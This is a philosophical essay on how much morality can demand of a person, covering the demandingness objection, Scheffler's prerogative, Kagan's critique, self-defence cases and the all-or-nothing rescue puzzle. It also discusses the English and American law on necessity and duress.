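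Another problem is that the rules are designed for a world in which nearly everyone accepts them. Suppose that extreme poverty would end if 90% of rich people gave 1% of their income. A woman has given her 1%, hardly anyone else has, and another $20 from her would pay for a child's treatment. Under the ideal rule, she has done enough. Liam Murphy's view, that nobody need do more than a fair share, has the same result. Hooker replies that the ideal code would include a rule about preventing disasters, which applies even when other people fail to act. But mass poverty is a disaster, so this rule could restore the demands that the theory was supposed to reduce. Hooker therefore limits the total sacrifice that the rule can require of a person over time. The limit may be sensible, but the theory supports it only if teaching a code with this limit would have better results than teaching rival codes,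 and nobody can calculate this with any precision.

### What a person could reasonably reject

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon argues, roughly, that an act is wrong if every principle permitting it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. People may object to a principle because of what it would do to them, and Scanlon compares their objections one at a time without adding them together. Sobel considers whether this idea could underlie the demandingness objection. It would explain why a woman need not give up her life to spare millions of people a headache, since none of them has an objection nearly as strong as hers. A weighting like Scheffler's has difficulty with such cases because it adds up the headaches.

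But if we never add up objections, the number of people affected stops mattering in cases where it seems important. Suppose a woman can save a million people from each losing a hand, but only by losing an arm. Losing an arm is somewhat worse than losing a hand, so her objection is stronger than any one of theirs. A strict comparison of individual losses therefore lets her refuse, which is hard to accept.

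The test can also be very demanding when one person stands to lose a great deal. Sally, who needs one of Joe's kidneys, can object to a principle that lets him refuse on the grounds that she would die, while he can object to a principle that makes him donate on the grounds that he would lose a kidney. If the larger loss decides the matter, Joe has to donate. Elizabeth Ashford argues that Scanlon's theory makes extreme demands in the present world for much the same reason, since people who die of poverty lose far more than others would lose by helping them.

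Scanlon did not intend this. His own principle of rescue requires only slight or moderate sacrifices. To justify that limit, as Sobel points out, he seems to need "a more moralized conception of the relevant costs", in which whether an objection is reasonable depends on something besides the size of the loss. Joe's prior claim to his own body might plausibly be such a consideration, but it would need its own defence, which the test of reasonable rejection does not provide.

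### The case against any limit

If none of these repairs works, one might conclude that the burden on the agent never limits the duty to do good. Singer gives the best-known argument for something close to this. He holds that we ought to prevent bad things from happening when we can do so "without thereby sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance". The drowning child illustrates the principle, and the low cost of aid makes it demanding. MacAskill, Meissner and Chappell (2023), in *The Demandingness Objection*, note that the price of a restaurant meal could buy several bednets, each of which protects two children from malaria for about two years. Neither this dinner nor the next is as important as protecting children from malaria, so the duty continues until giving more would mean sacrificing something of comparable importance.

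Because wading in requires so little sacrifice, the pond case supports a weaker principle just as well, that we must prevent great harms when we can do so with little sacrifice. An argument for the stronger principle also needs a reason to think that the duty does not stop at some intermediate level of sacrifice.

Kagan tries to provide this reason by shifting the burden of proof. In *The Limits of Morality* (1989), he begins with the duty to promote the good, which he thinks all plausible moral views contain in some form. Anyone who believes that the duty has a limit must then justify the limit, and he argues that nobody has. His method is easier to see in an earlier review essay, *Does Consequentialism Demand Too Much?* (1984). There he points out that a defender of ordinary morality has to explain why people may sometimes refuse to make a sacrifice, why they must sometimes make one, and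 why they may still make one that nobody can require of them. Most arguments explain one of these in a way that rules out another.

He criticizes David Heyd's claim in *Supererogation* (1982) that reasons to pursue one's own ends and reasons to promote general welfare cannot be compared in strength. This would explain why a man may either make a great sacrifice or refuse it. But if the two kinds of reason are incomparable, he may also refuse to save a life when saving it would require only a negligible sacrifice. Thomas Nagel's view has the opposite problem. He thinks a woman who badly wants to become a first-rate pianist has a reason to practise that other people lack, and that this reason can outweigh the good she would do by helping them. But if it does outweigh that good, she seems to make a mistake when she gives up the piano to help. Parfit's direct weighing has the same problem.

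Heyd also argues that it is unjust to require a person to work ceaselessly for other people's welfare. Kagan answers that this confuses what society may impose with what the person ought to do. It could be monstrous for the state to seize Joe's kidney and still wrong for Joe to withhold it. Many people who say that a sacrifice is "too much to ask" may be thinking about compulsion, but an objection to enforcing a duty does not show that there is no duty.

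Kagan's criticisms of Heyd and Nagel seem right, but the kind of weighted permission that Thomas Hurka and Esther Shubert propose avoids both problems, since a large enough good can outweigh it and nobody has to use it. That leaves Kagan's demand for a deeper justification, but, as Scheffler says, consequentialists have no better one for their own principle.

People can also accept some duty to promote the good without first accepting an unlimited duty and then making exceptions to it. A man who agrees to lend his neighbour a ladder does not need a special reason for not lending her his car. Kagan could say that the child's life matters just as much when the rescue requires a large sacrifice, so the reason for the duty is still there. That is true, but it does not settle whether that reason is enough to require the rescue however large the sacrifice.

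Defenders of extreme demands also say that if we do not live up to them, the fault lies in us and not in morality. They are right to say this to people who appeal to what everyone does, since widespread cheating on taxes does not make cheating permissible. Catherine Wilson suggests that people who deny the demands may be trying to justify keeping their privileges. Her suspicion is reasonable when they are asked to give up theatre tickets, but less so when they are asked to give up a kidney, because having two kidneys is not a privilege of the rich. But the objector need not rely on what people usually do. She can say that Joe knows all the facts, thinks carefully, keeps his kidney and does nothing wrong. Defenders can call his refusal a failing only if they have already established that he had a duty to donate.

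MacAskill and colleagues try to establish this with an analogy. Most people accept that morality may require someone to give up their property or even their life in wartime, and they argue that the stakes are just as high today because of extreme poverty and factory farming. The analogy makes it hard to believe that there is a fixed limit on what morality can require. But wartime duties usually belong to a scheme that protects the people who bear them, like the duty of York's village guard, who slept safely on the nights when others kept watch. A donor who buys bednets for strangers isn't part of such a scheme, so we would need another argument to show that she has to give as much.

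### Whose losses count

Sobel grants that many people feel the force of the demandingness objection, but he argues that it persuades only those who have already rejected consequentialism. In his example, Sally will die without one of Joe's kidneys. Consequentialism requires Joe to give her one, while ordinary morality lets him refuse. If the objection is only that a theory leaves someone with too great a loss, Sally has a stronger complaint against ordinary morality than Joe has against consequentialism. To side with Joe, the objector must hold that losses a theory requires people to bear count for more than losses it allows them to suffer by not requiring others to help. Consequentialists deny this, so Sobel concludes that the objection cannot give anyone a reason to abandon consequentialism.

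The same assumption explains why satisficing looks less demanding than maximising. Satisficing lightens the helper's burden but leaves a larger one on the people who go without help, so it looks less demanding only if we already discount their burden.

Sobel considers several ways of avoiding this conclusion. One is to say that a theory's "demands" are just the things it requires. He replies that we can use the word this way, but then we need a reason to care so much about demands and so little about other losses. Another is to say that consequentialism is objectionable because it is relentless, but hunger is relentless too. A third is to say that having to impose a loss on oneself is especially hard. Sobel compares rejecting a theory on this ground to rejecting a tax code because the rates are high while ignoring what the taxes pay for. A theory that requires Joe to help others also requires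 others to help Joe, and he could be better off under it overall.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hurka takes the charge to be that the demandingness objection only repeats the complaint that consequentialism permits too much, because both depend on the distinction between causing a loss and allowing it. He replies that the objection does not need this distinction. A prohibition on killing is demanding for someone who can survive only by killing, yet it requires him to allow his own death, not to cause it. In Hurka's view, all that matters is that the duty applies to the person. He adds that W. D. Ross's theory is open to only one of the two complaints. Similarly, Tanyi argues in *Moral Demands and Ethical Theory* that one can defend the distinction between doing and allowing without affecting how demanding consequentialism is.

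This shows that the two complaints are different, but I doubt that it answers Sobel. His argument works even if they differ, because it needs only the premise that the objector gives less weight to losses that a theory permits. Hurka gives those losses no weight at all when he counts only the effects on the person who has the duty. Sobel also imagines a theory that is like ordinary morality except that people may do whatever they please to Joe. The theory requires nothing extra of Joe, but he has every reason to complain about it. Hurka could say that Joe's complaint is about lack of protection, and that would be a better description. We would still need to know why a complaint about demands should prevail over one about lack of protection when the second concerns a much greater loss.

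A better reply to Sobel is that every counterexample to a theory assumes something the theory denies. Someone who objects that consequentialism would let a sheriff hang an innocent man to prevent a riot is assuming that the hanging would be wrong. A consequentialist may disagree, but nobody thinks this makes the example worthless. Tedesco (2011), in *Intuitions and the demands of consequentialism*, observes that the charge of begging the question may itself beg a question about how credible such intuitions are. If the judgement that Joe may keep his kidney is credible in its own right, it counts against consequentialism, even if the size of his loss does not fully explain why he may keep it.

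Sobel is still right that the size of the loss cannot be the full explanation. York supports him by changing the village example so that attackers come every few nights. Guard duty is now extremely dangerous, and the danger is no longer a rare misfortune, but a guard who sees attackers must still blow the horn. Ordinary morality can therefore impose very heavy burdens too. So anyone who claims an exception has to explain why their loss should prevail over what may be a greater loss to someone else, as well as how much they would lose. Woollard tries to do this by appealing to people's authority over their own bodies, and Lazar by appealing to moral status.

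### Wrong but blameless

Some consequentialists keep the requirement, so Joe acts wrongly by keeping his kidney, but they say we should not blame him for it. MacAskill and colleagues say that utilitarians should judge blame, like everything else, by its consequences. Blaming people whenever they fail to do the most good would discourage them from trying, so it is better to praise them for steps in the right direction. Scalar consequentialism, which Alastair Norcross defends, gives up the idea of a requirement. It ranks acts from better to worse without marking a point where duty ends. Giving 10% of one's income is better than giving 1%, which is better than giving nothing.

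The first proposal offers forgiveness, although the objectors asked about permission. It also makes the excuse depend on the effects of blame, which have no essential connection to Joe's burden. On this account, burglars would be blameless if blaming them made them burgle more, and it would be right to blame a theatre-goer for buying a ticket if shaming rich people made them generous. More familiar excuses depend on the agent's situation, but they do not cover every failure to make a sacrifice. A person who did not know that her money could save lives has an excuse, as does one who was following a sensible rule of thumb. Someone who knows exactly what the money could do and buys the ticket anyway has neither excuse.

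An excuse also leaves a person with something to answer for. A witness who lies because a gang has threatened her should regret the lie and correct it as soon as she safely can. It would be odd to expect Joe to apologise to Sally's family for keeping both his kidneys. Stephen Darwall, whose view Sobel discusses, thinks that moral obligation is conceptually tied to what people can hold one another responsible for. If so, someone who understood the facts and was in control of himself did nothing wrong by refusing if nobody could fairly blame him for it. MacAskill and colleagues accept that the utilitarian notion of wrongness differs from the ordinary one, which has much more to do with blame. But then calling Joe's refusal "wrong" means little more than that he could have done better, which he can accept.

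The idea of blameless wrongdoing fits better when the duty is clear and its burden overwhelms the person. If York's guard panics and hides, she has wronged the other villagers, though some of them might forgive her.

Sobel suggests that morality may still require Joe to donate, but that people do not always have most reason to do what morality requires. Similarly, someone can agree that etiquette calls for a handwritten thank-you letter but see no strong reason to write one. On this view, Joe's refusal would be immoral but reasonable. Many people will find it hard to think of morality this way, but the possibility matters for experiments because a person who calls a sacrifice unreasonable may not mean that it is morally optional.

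### Experiments on costly requirements

Philosophers who raise the demandingness objection usually assume that most people share their intuition. Bruder and Tanyi (2014), in *Overdemanding Consequentialism?*, tested this assumption in two experiments, an online survey and a game adapted from behavioural economics. In one of the survey's four imaginary situations, a newly qualified civil engineer can go to an African country to build an orphanage that nobody else will build. A friend then offers the engineer a job at home. Depending on the version, the job is ordinary, very lucrative, the engineer's dream job, or both very lucrative and a dream job. The better the offer, the more the engineer gives up by going to Africa, while the children's need stays the same.

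In a second study, Tanyi and Bruder (2014), in *Consequentialism and Its Demands*, used eight situations and a sample that represented the German population by gender, age and education. They again varied two kinds of cost separately. Objective costs are things like money, where nearly everyone agrees that losing more is worse, and subjective costs depend on how much the person cares about what they would lose. The researchers assigned each participant at random to one of the four combinations of high and low cost, and that participant read all eight situations in the same combination. Three of the situations show how the versions differed:

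| Sacrifice | Objective cost, low or high | Subjective cost, low or high |
|---|---|---|
| Giving your jacket to a freezing homeless person | It cost 30 euros, or 180 euros | It is nothing special, or it is your favourite |
| Missing a job interview to help after a flood | There are fifteen other candidates, or only one | You doubt that the job would suit you, or you are certain that it would |
| Giving up a long journey to pay for medicines in Africa | The charity asks for a small part of your inheritance, or all of it | You have no special wish to go, or you have long dreamed of going |

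Bruder and Tanyi found that, on average, people judged more extreme demands to be less reasonable. But even when the demands were highest, too few people disagreed with the consequentialist answer for the researchers to call the objection a widely shared intuition. As a rough guide to what counts as widely shared, they cite other studies of moral intuitions, which have often found agreement of around 90%. Tanyi and Bruder report that the representative study replicated these findings, so the findings do not seem peculiar to the students in the earlier research.

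The first finding suggests that burdens do affect what people think it is reasonable to ask, as defenders of a prerogative would expect. The second should make philosophers more careful about claiming to know what "we" find absurd. But the sacrifices in these situations, such as a 180-euro jacket or a dream job, are much smaller than those in the philosophical examples, such as losing a kidney or dying for two strangers. Most of the situations also involve a single sacrifice, while much of the objection to consequentialism concerns sacrifices that never end. The situations also mix different duties. In one, an employee can win a promotion by recommending a factory that will pollute scarce groundwater in Ethiopia. People who reject the promotion may be thinking of a duty not to harm, so we can learn little from their answer about how much anyone must give up to help.

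The wording of the representative study causes another difficulty. After participants said what they would do, the researchers asked, "Overall, what is the thing to do?", and offered the same two answers, such as keeping the jacket or giving it away. Someone who thinks that giving it away is admirable but optional has no way to say so. She will probably choose the generous answer, which counts as agreement with consequentialism even though she accepts a permission that consequentialists deny. It would be better to ask whether a person who kept the jacket would be doing something wrong.

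Even a perfect survey would not settle the philosophical dispute. Bruder and Tanyi argue that the more people share an intuition, the more likely it is to be correct. That is plausible if people reach the intuition independently, but much less so if they all learned it through the same moral education. In *How to Gauge Moral Intuitions?*, Bruder and Tanyi (2014) also allow that a theory with counterintuitive implications may be the best one available.

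## Whether a burden can justify harming others

Scheffler's rule lets people multiply their own losses by M before comparing them with other people's, whether they would cause those other losses or only fail to prevent them. Most people believe that a man need not pay $10,000 to save a stranger's life. Shelly Kagan objected in 1984 that any M large enough to let him keep his money also seems large enough to let him kill his rich uncle to inherit $10,000.

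Suppose, for example, that $10,000 is worth 2 units of welfare to the nephew and that a life is worth 1,000. M must then be at least 500 for him to be allowed to keep his savings and let the stranger die. But if M is 500, the inheritance also counts for 1,000, as much as his uncle's life. A lower M would protect the uncle, but it would also oblige the nephew to pay to save the stranger.

Ordinary morality avoids the dilemma by prohibiting murder. Scheffler left such agent-centred restrictions out of his theory because he could not find a good justification for them. They forbid a person to kill one innocent man even when that is the only way to prevent five similar killings, and it is hard to explain how an objection to killing could support a rule that leads to more of it. But a theory with a prerogative and no restrictions permits acts that even consequentialism forbids. A consequentialist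 can condemn the nephew on the grounds that the uncle loses far more than the nephew gains.

### Scheffler's replies

Scheffler began his 1992 reply to Kagan by noting that the two cases are not well matched, since one victim is a stranger and the other is an uncle. A fairer comparison would be with a nephew who refuses to pay $10,000 to stop someone else from murdering his uncle, and it is much less obvious that he is permitted to refuse. Scheffler did not rest his defence on this point, because he assumed that Kagan could find a better-matched pair of cases.

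His first main reply is that forgoing the inheritance is less of a burden to the nephew than giving up his savings. People usually mind losing what they already have more than they mind not getting something new. More importantly, the inheritance comes with fear, shame and the risk of prison, and the nephew may lose the people he loves. He is probably better off without it. If so, he loses nothing by forgoing it, and M can be large enough that he may keep his savings but may not kill. People would also lose nothing by refraining from most other harm they could do. Feeding everyone who is starving abroad would use up a household's money and time, but it is no trouble to refrain from sending them poisoned food.

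This shows that the theory would allow far fewer murders than Kagan's example suggests, but it does not help with a nephew who feels no remorse and will not be caught. For him the inheritance is pure gain, and Scheffler admits that his theory then "seems to reward psychopathy". Ordinary people, too, might come to find killing less of a burden. Perhaps it horrifies them because they believe it is worse than letting someone die. Scheffler's theory does not say that it is worse, so their horror might fade if they came to accept the theory. Scheffler replies that the horror may not depend on the moral belief, and that even an untroubled murderer may not really benefit from his crime. Both points may be true, but the uncle's complaint is surely about what will happen to him, and this reply makes the wrongness of the murder depend on its effect on his nephew.

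Scheffler does consider the costs to other people. He says that if everyone killed for profit, life would be like a war of all against all, whereas people already keep their savings while strangers die, and the results are bad but bearable. But one secret killing would not start such a war. To use this point, Scheffler would have to apply his test to general rules instead of single acts, and argue that a rule against profitable killing does enough good to outweigh the burden on those who would have gained by killing. He thinks this is plausible but admits that he has not worked out how the weighing would go.

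His other main reply changes the prerogative. In the new "no-harm" version, people may give extra weight to their own interests only if they do not harm anyone in pursuing a less than optimal result. The nephew may keep his savings but may not kill. Scheffler had proposed something like this in his doctoral dissertation but dropped it because he thought that any reason for the ban would also be a reason for full agent-centred restrictions. By 1992 he had changed his mind. A ban on harming is easier to teach and obey than a requirement to prevent harm, and it fits the way people ordinarily think about responsibility. If morality permits some acts that fall short of the best, these are sensible grounds for permitting failures to help but not attacks, but they are not grounds for forbidding a harm that would have the best outcome.

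The no-harm version blocks Kagan's case, and Scheffler is right that it is consistent. He does not claim to have proved that the prerogative must take this form, and he leaves the matter open for anyone unpersuaded by the ban's practical advantages. The version also has some odd results. For example, a penniless nephew who can save five lives only by killing his uncle and giving away the inheritance may still kill him, because the theory always permits bringing about the best outcome.

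Scheffler mentions another result, which a flood can illustrate. Edward can stay on high ground while five neighbours drown. He can open a sluice, which will crush his arm and send the water over a farm, drowning two people there instead. Or he can block the breach with his own body, which will kill him but save everyone else. Suppose that M is large enough for him to refuse both sacrifices. He may then stay where he is or block the breach, but he may not open the sluice, although three fewer people would die than if he stayed put. If he couldn't block the breach, opening the sluice would be the best option, and he would be free to take it. The prohibition makes some sense, since the two people on the farm could complain that he was drowning them to save himself. But his five neighbours might still wonder why he may leave them to die and yet may not lose an arm to rescue them.

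### Does personal cost count against a duty not to harm?

Most of Kagan's opponents accept both a permission to favour oneself and separate duties not to kill, injure or lie. They disagree about whether the permission has any force against those duties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three views.

On one view, the burden on the agent counts against every duty but seldom outweighs a duty not to harm. A woman who would lose both legs by saving a stranger may let him die, but she may not kill him to keep her legs, because the duty not to kill is much stronger than the duty to save. Thomas Hurka illustrates this by supposing that you may intentionally kill an innocent person only if this saves at least 100 lives, and that your permission to save your own life is as strong as a duty to save ten people. Saving only yourself then never comes close to justifying the killing. But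 your permission can lower the number of lives required, so that the killing may need to save only 90 people if you are one of them.

The total reaches 100 only if your life is counted twice. The 90 lives, including yours, count for 90, as they would for anyone, and your permission adds another ten. If your life counted for ten in total, you and the 89 others would come to 99, and the killing would still be wrong. Hurka and Shubert's view allows this double counting, but the consequence is peculiar. If two people could each save the same 90 lives by killing the same man, only the one whose own life was at risk would be allowed to do it.

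Judith Jarvis Thomson, Victor Tadros and Helen Frowe reject this. They hold that a killing can never become permissible because the killer is the one who benefits. If a killing must save 100 lives to be justified, it must save 100 even when the killer's own life is one of them. This fits most people's reaction to the nephew, and also to smaller harms, such as breaking somebody's leg to avoid breaking your own. But Kagan questions how defenders of a prerogative can justify this view. If a person's own losses matter enough to outweigh a duty to rescue, it seems arbitrary to say that they count for nothing against a duty not to harm.

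Frowe agrees with Kagan that a prerogative would have to weigh against both kinds of duty, but she draws the opposite conclusion from most defenders of prerogatives. In an interview with Daniel Rhodes, *Self-Defense, Necessary Force, and the Ethics of Modern Warfare*, she argues that prerogatives do not help to justify harming, which is a good reason to doubt that they justify failing to save. On her account, a duty to rescue is a duty to make yourself useful to other people, and because people are not tools, there is a limit to what they must bear to be useful. You must break an arm if that is necessary to save a drowning man, but you need not lose a leg. You may also save one of your own legs instead of both of Alice's, even though you would have to save both of Alice's legs before one of Ben's. Frowe's *Help! The Ethics of Rescue* (2026) develops this account and connects the right to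 refuse a rescue with the wrongness of being forced to make one.

Frowe can answer Kagan's question about consistency. A person who leaves Alice alone is not making herself useful to Alice, so a limit on how useful people must be has no bearing on whether they may attack her. Fiona Woollard's argument from ownership leads to a similar conclusion. If Joe may keep his kidney because it is his, then for the same reason Sally may not take it, however badly she needs it. By contrast, Scheffler's original ground for the prerogative, that people naturally care more about their own projects, applies to harming as readily as to refusing aid, since the nephew also cares about his inheritance. So the scope of the permission depends on why people have it. Frowe still needs to explain why an arm is not too much to ask but a leg is, and that is no easier than choosing a value for M.

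Many ordinary cases do not help to decide between these views. The farmer who drives her cattle through a neighbour's wheat to escape a fire harms him to avoid a loss to herself. But a passing stranger would also be justified in driving them through the wheat for her, because the cattle are worth more than the crop. The justification therefore does not depend on the loss being her own. To decide between the views, we need to know whether a person may inflict some harms to protect herself that nobody else may inflict on her behalf.

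### The falling man and the trolley

Robert Nozick described a possible example in 1974. Suppose the wind blows a man down a well, and a woman is trapped at the bottom. If he lands on her, he will survive but she will be crushed. She can save herself only by vaporising him with a ray gun. He has done nothing wrong, and killing him saves no more lives than it takes, but many people think it is permissible for her to do so.

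Thomson thinks the woman may kill the falling man because he has no right not to be killed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021), she holds that he will violate the woman's right to life by landing on her, even though he cannot help it, and that he therefore loses his own right. If so, the woman's burden does not have to outweigh anything. Critics object that on this account a falling stone would also violate the woman's rights. Thomson can answer that only moral agents can have duties or violate rights. A harder case for her is a person who innocently blocks the only exit from a burning building. If someone who blocks the exit out of malice violates the rights of the people inside, and violating rights does not require choice, then the innocent person violates them too. Thomson denies that anyone may kill him, but it is hard to see how her account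 allows her to deny it.

Michael Otsuka concludes that the woman may not fire at the falling man, because he is no more responsible for the danger than a bystander would be, and she would not be allowed to kill a bystander. This position is consistent, but it requires her to let herself be crushed.

Jonathan Quong defends her permission without denying the man's rights. On Public Ethics Radio, he called the case a tragic one in which neither person has done anything wrong and the woman may infringe the man's rights because she may give special weight to her own life. Two further judgements support him, though they are less firm than the original one. If the man also had a ray gun, it seems that he could shoot first to save himself, and a spectator at the top of the well should probably not take sides. Quong's account explains both judgements, since the man and the woman have the same permission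 and the spectator does not. Thomson's account does not support these judgements, because someone who has lost his right not to be killed has no claim to fight back, and others may normally help the person he threatens.

Some philosophers find the same pattern in a version of the trolley problem. A runaway trolley is about to hit you, and you can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill a woman. A stranger at the switch may not divert it, because he has no good reason to prefer your life to hers, but some people think you may. Yet almost no one thinks you may stop the trolley by throwing her in front of it, though the result is the same. Frances Kamm and Quong both hold that a person's own interests can weigh against some duties not to harm but not others. In *Agent-Relative Prerogatives to Do Harm* (2016), Quong argues from a famous case in which most people accept an act that kills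 an innocent person who has not lost his rights, even though the act does not produce a better outcome. He claims that some intentional killings in self-defence are relevantly similar.

The permission clearly needs a limit. Quong says that without one, it would let people grab a bystander to shield themselves from a bullet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds the example of eating a baby to avoid starvation. A rule that people may cause deaths they foresee but not deaths they intend would forbid the woman in the well from defending herself, because she aims at the falling man and survives by destroying him. Quong relies instead on a ban on using people. The woman would have been safe if the falling man had never existed, and the trolley would have missed you even if the side track had been empty, so neither case involves using anyone. Grabbing a bystander as a shield does, because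 the shield depends on the bystander's body to stop the bullet.

Quong's ban sorts the cases well, though it has to be stretched to cover some of them. Trampling someone who blocks a narrow escape route seems wrong, although you would be better off if he were not there. The ban covers this case because it also protects the space that people occupy. But a diverted trolley also runs through the space where the other person is standing, so the extended ban may forbid diverting it, which its defenders want to allow.

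It is also unclear why a ban on using people should cancel the weight of the agent's burden. The ban could instead be a very strong duty. Suppose that diverting a trolley onto one person is permissible if it saves five, but throwing someone in front of it is permissible only if that saves 100. Suppose also that your own life counts as one and your permission to favor yourself adds ten. The total of eleven exceeds the five needed to justify diverting the trolley from yourself, but falls far short of the 100 needed to justify throwing someone in front of it. The burden has the same weight in both cases, but the duties differ in strength. This would answer Kagan's challenge, since the agent's burden would count against every duty.

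If it takes saving ten lives to justify diverting the trolley onto two people, the arithmetic implies that you may also divert it onto them to save only yourself, which is hard to believe. The two approaches also disagree about whether a person may throw someone in front of the trolley to save 90 people including herself. Few of us have a reliable intuition about the difference between 90 lives and 100, so this case is unlikely to settle which approach is right. The safest conclusion is that the burden on the agent may sometimes justify killing an innocent person who threatens her, may perhaps justify turning a threat away from herself, and does not by itself justify using anyone to survive.

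### Necessity and duress in criminal law

The example of eating a baby resembles a real Victorian case, R v Dudley and Stephens. A yacht sank and left its crew adrift in a small boat with almost nothing to eat. After several weeks, Dudley, the captain, with the agreement of Stephens, the mate, killed the ship's boy, who was already very ill. They and another sailor lived on the boy's body until a passing ship rescued them.

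The judges held that the men had committed murder. They asked who could be entitled to decide which life to take, and noted that the sailors had chosen the weakest. They also thought that duty sometimes requires people to sacrifice their lives, as a captain may have to for his passengers. They accepted that a court must sometimes set a standard that its own members might fail to meet. The court sentenced the men to death, but the Crown reduced the sentence to a short prison term. The burden therefore led to mercy after the conviction, but the court did not accept it as a justification or an excuse.

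English law is more generous when the pressure comes from another person. Someone who drives a getaway car because a gang will otherwise kill him can plead duress, and he goes free if the plea succeeds. Lawyers usually regard duress as an excuse, a concession to human weakness. But in the 1980s the House of Lords, then the highest court for English cases, refused to allow the defence for murder in R v Howe. The defendants had taken part in killings and said they had acted out of fear of another man. The Lords thought that the law should protect innocent life, and that an ordinary person can be expected to risk death rather than take it.

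That is a good reason for denying that the killing was justified, because the killer saves no more lives than he takes and uses an innocent person to escape the threat. It is a weaker reason for denying him an excuse, because an excuse depends on whether a decent person in his position could have been expected to do better. The judges in Dudley and Stephens doubted that they would have done better themselves. There are other arguments for the rule in Howe, such as that a gang leader could otherwise give his followers a defence simply by threatening them. These concern the rule's effects and do not show that everyone who gives in to such a threat is to blame.

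The decision in Howe also covers people who help a murderer without killing anyone themselves. In one of two threats that philosophers have discussed, a gunman will kill you unless you shoot an innocent person. In the other, his gun is locked in a safe, and he will kill you unless you give him the code so that he can shoot her. Many people see a significant moral difference between the two, because doing harm seems harder to justify than enabling someone else to do it. Under Howe, duress is no defence to murder in either case.

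The Model Penal Code, a model statute that the American Law Institute completed in the 1960s, separates justification from excuse more clearly. Its choice-of-evils provision justifies an act that a person believes necessary to avoid harm to himself or someone else, as long as the harm avoided is greater than the harm that the law was meant to prevent. This test gives a person's own life the same weight as anyone else's, so he cannot justify killing one person to save only himself. The Code's drafters thought the provision could justify killing a few people to save many, for example by flooding a farm to save a town. The Code treats duress as an excuse, available when unlawful force or the threat of it would have overcome a person of reasonable firmness. It makes no exception for murder, though many American states have kept one.

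| Situation | English law after Howe | Model Penal Code |
|---|---|---|
| A starving sailor kills one person to save only himself | Neither justified nor excused | Neither justified nor excused |
| Starving sailors kill one person to save several | Neither, on the authority of Dudley and Stephens | Possibly justified as the lesser evil |
| A man kills one person because a gunman will otherwise kill him | Neither justified nor excused | Not justified, but possibly excused by duress |
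| A man drives a getaway car because a gang will otherwise kill him | Excused if the plea of duress succeeds | Possibly justified, and otherwise possibly excused |

Neither system lets a killer claim justification by giving his own life extra weight. An English court once allowed surgeons to separate conjoined twins, knowing that the operation would kill the weaker one, because both would otherwise have died. But the surgeons were not saving themselves, and anyone in their place would have had the same justification. On this point the law is closest to the views of Thomson, Tadros and Frowe. A person's special concern for his own survival matters mainly to whether he has an excuse. Even there, the Code treats a gunman's threat differently from starvation, although both may make a person equally desperate.

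The permission that Quong describes does not fully match either a justification or an excuse in law. A person harmed by a justified act generally has no right to resist it, and other people may help to carry it out. An act that is only excused is still wrongful, so the victim may resist and others may help him. Quong thinks the woman in the well does no wrong by firing, the falling man may fire back, and a third person should leave them both alone.

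## What is still owed when a burden excuses

A burden that justifies an exception to a requirement rarely removes the requirement altogether. A man who is allowed to refuse to swim out to a drowning stranger should still throw a rope, and a woman who is allowed to keep her grocery money might still have to give up a restaurant meal. Church law similarly expects a person who is too weak to keep a whole fast to keep the part he can. In all these examples, doing less is also less of a burden. Cases in which doing part of what is required is as burdensome as doing all of it are more puzzling.

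### The all-or-nothing problem

Joe Horton published the best-known case of this kind in 2017. As Pummer (2019), in *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing*, presents it, two children are about to die. You can do nothing, sacrifice your arms to save one child, or sacrifice your arms to save both. It seems that you may do nothing, because two arms are a great deal to lose. It also seems wrong to save only one child, because you could save the other at no further cost. Horton noticed that these two judgements lead to a strange conclusion:

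1. It is permissible to save neither child.
2. It is wrong to save only one.
3. If one act is permissible and another is wrong, you ought to do the permissible act rather than the wrong one.
4. So you ought to save neither child rather than save only one.

Suppose a man dislikes one of the children. He is willing to lose his arms to save the other, but he is not going to save both. If the conclusion is right, he should stay away, and a child he was willing to save will die.

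Horton's solution is to make the permission in step 1 depend on what the rescuer is willing to do. Someone who is unwilling to lose his arms for either child may do nothing. But someone who is willing to lose them for one child cannot use that loss to justify leaving the other. He ought to save both, and if he won't, he ought at least to save one.

Pummer raises two difficulties for Horton's view. Anyone who makes a sacrifice for others must have been willing to make it, so the view implies that they do no more than duty requires. Horton can reply that being so willing is itself beyond duty. The second difficulty seems more serious. Suppose two bystanders both keep their arms, but one was torn and remained willing to go in throughout, while the other never considered it. Horton's view implies that the first acted wrongly and the second did not, so the more selfish person is required to do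 less.

Pummer instead rejects step 3, at least as advice to people who have already ruled out one of their options. The principle looks sound in some cases. If you aren't going to say something nice, for example, you ought to say nothing rather than something nasty. But suppose that one button will save a hundred children, and a second will save the same hundred and also prevent another child from losing a foot. Pressing either button will drop you into a pit of red-hot coals. You may surely refuse to press either. It also seems wrong to press the first button, since that lets a child lose a foot for no reason. The principle then implies that if you aren't going to press the second button, you ought to let all hundred children die, which is absurd.

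On Pummer's view, a person who is not going to do the best thing may do the best of what remains, or anything that was permissible from the start. A rescuer who won't save both children may therefore save one or neither. With three children, she ought to save all three or none. If she won't save all three, she may save two or none, but she may not save only one.

This still leaves the odd result that a wrong act can be better than a permissible one. Muñoz's *Three Paradoxes of Supererogation* explains how that is possible by giving each option two scores. One measures the reasons for choosing it, and the other the agent's permission to choose it in order to avoid harm to herself.

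| Option | Reasons | Permission |
|---|---|---|
| Save neither | 1 | 10 |
| Save one | 5 | 0 |
| Save both | 10 | 0 |

An option is wrong if the reasons for some alternative outweigh the option's own reasons and permission together. The reasons for saving both children therefore make it wrong to save only one, which has a combined score of 5, but not to save neither, which has a combined score of 11. This is so even though there is more reason to save one child than to save neither. Step 3 seemed obvious because people tend to picture all acts on a single scale, with the wrong ones at the bottom. But if there were only one scale, it would be hard to see how anyone could be free to refuse a heroic rescue.

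The permission protects the rescuer's arms, and she loses them whether she saves one child or both, so it gives no support to saving only one. Gordon-Solmon (2020) gives the same explanation, that keeping her arms is the only protected interest the rescuer has at stake. Ownership does not usually entitle people to use what is theirs however they like, which weakens the objection that the rescuer may sacrifice her arms as she chooses because they belong to her. For example, a fisherman might be entitled to keep his boat in harbour during a storm, but if he takes it out to a wreck and has room for two survivors, he can't justify leaving one in the water on the grounds that the boat is his.

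The person who saves one child does not deserve more blame than the person who saves neither. In *Impermissible yet Praiseworthy*, Pummer argues that someone who rescues fewer people than she could, at great cost to herself, may act wrongly and still deserve more praise than someone who permissibly rescues nobody. That seems right, because although part of what she did was unjustified, she gave up her arms for a stranger.

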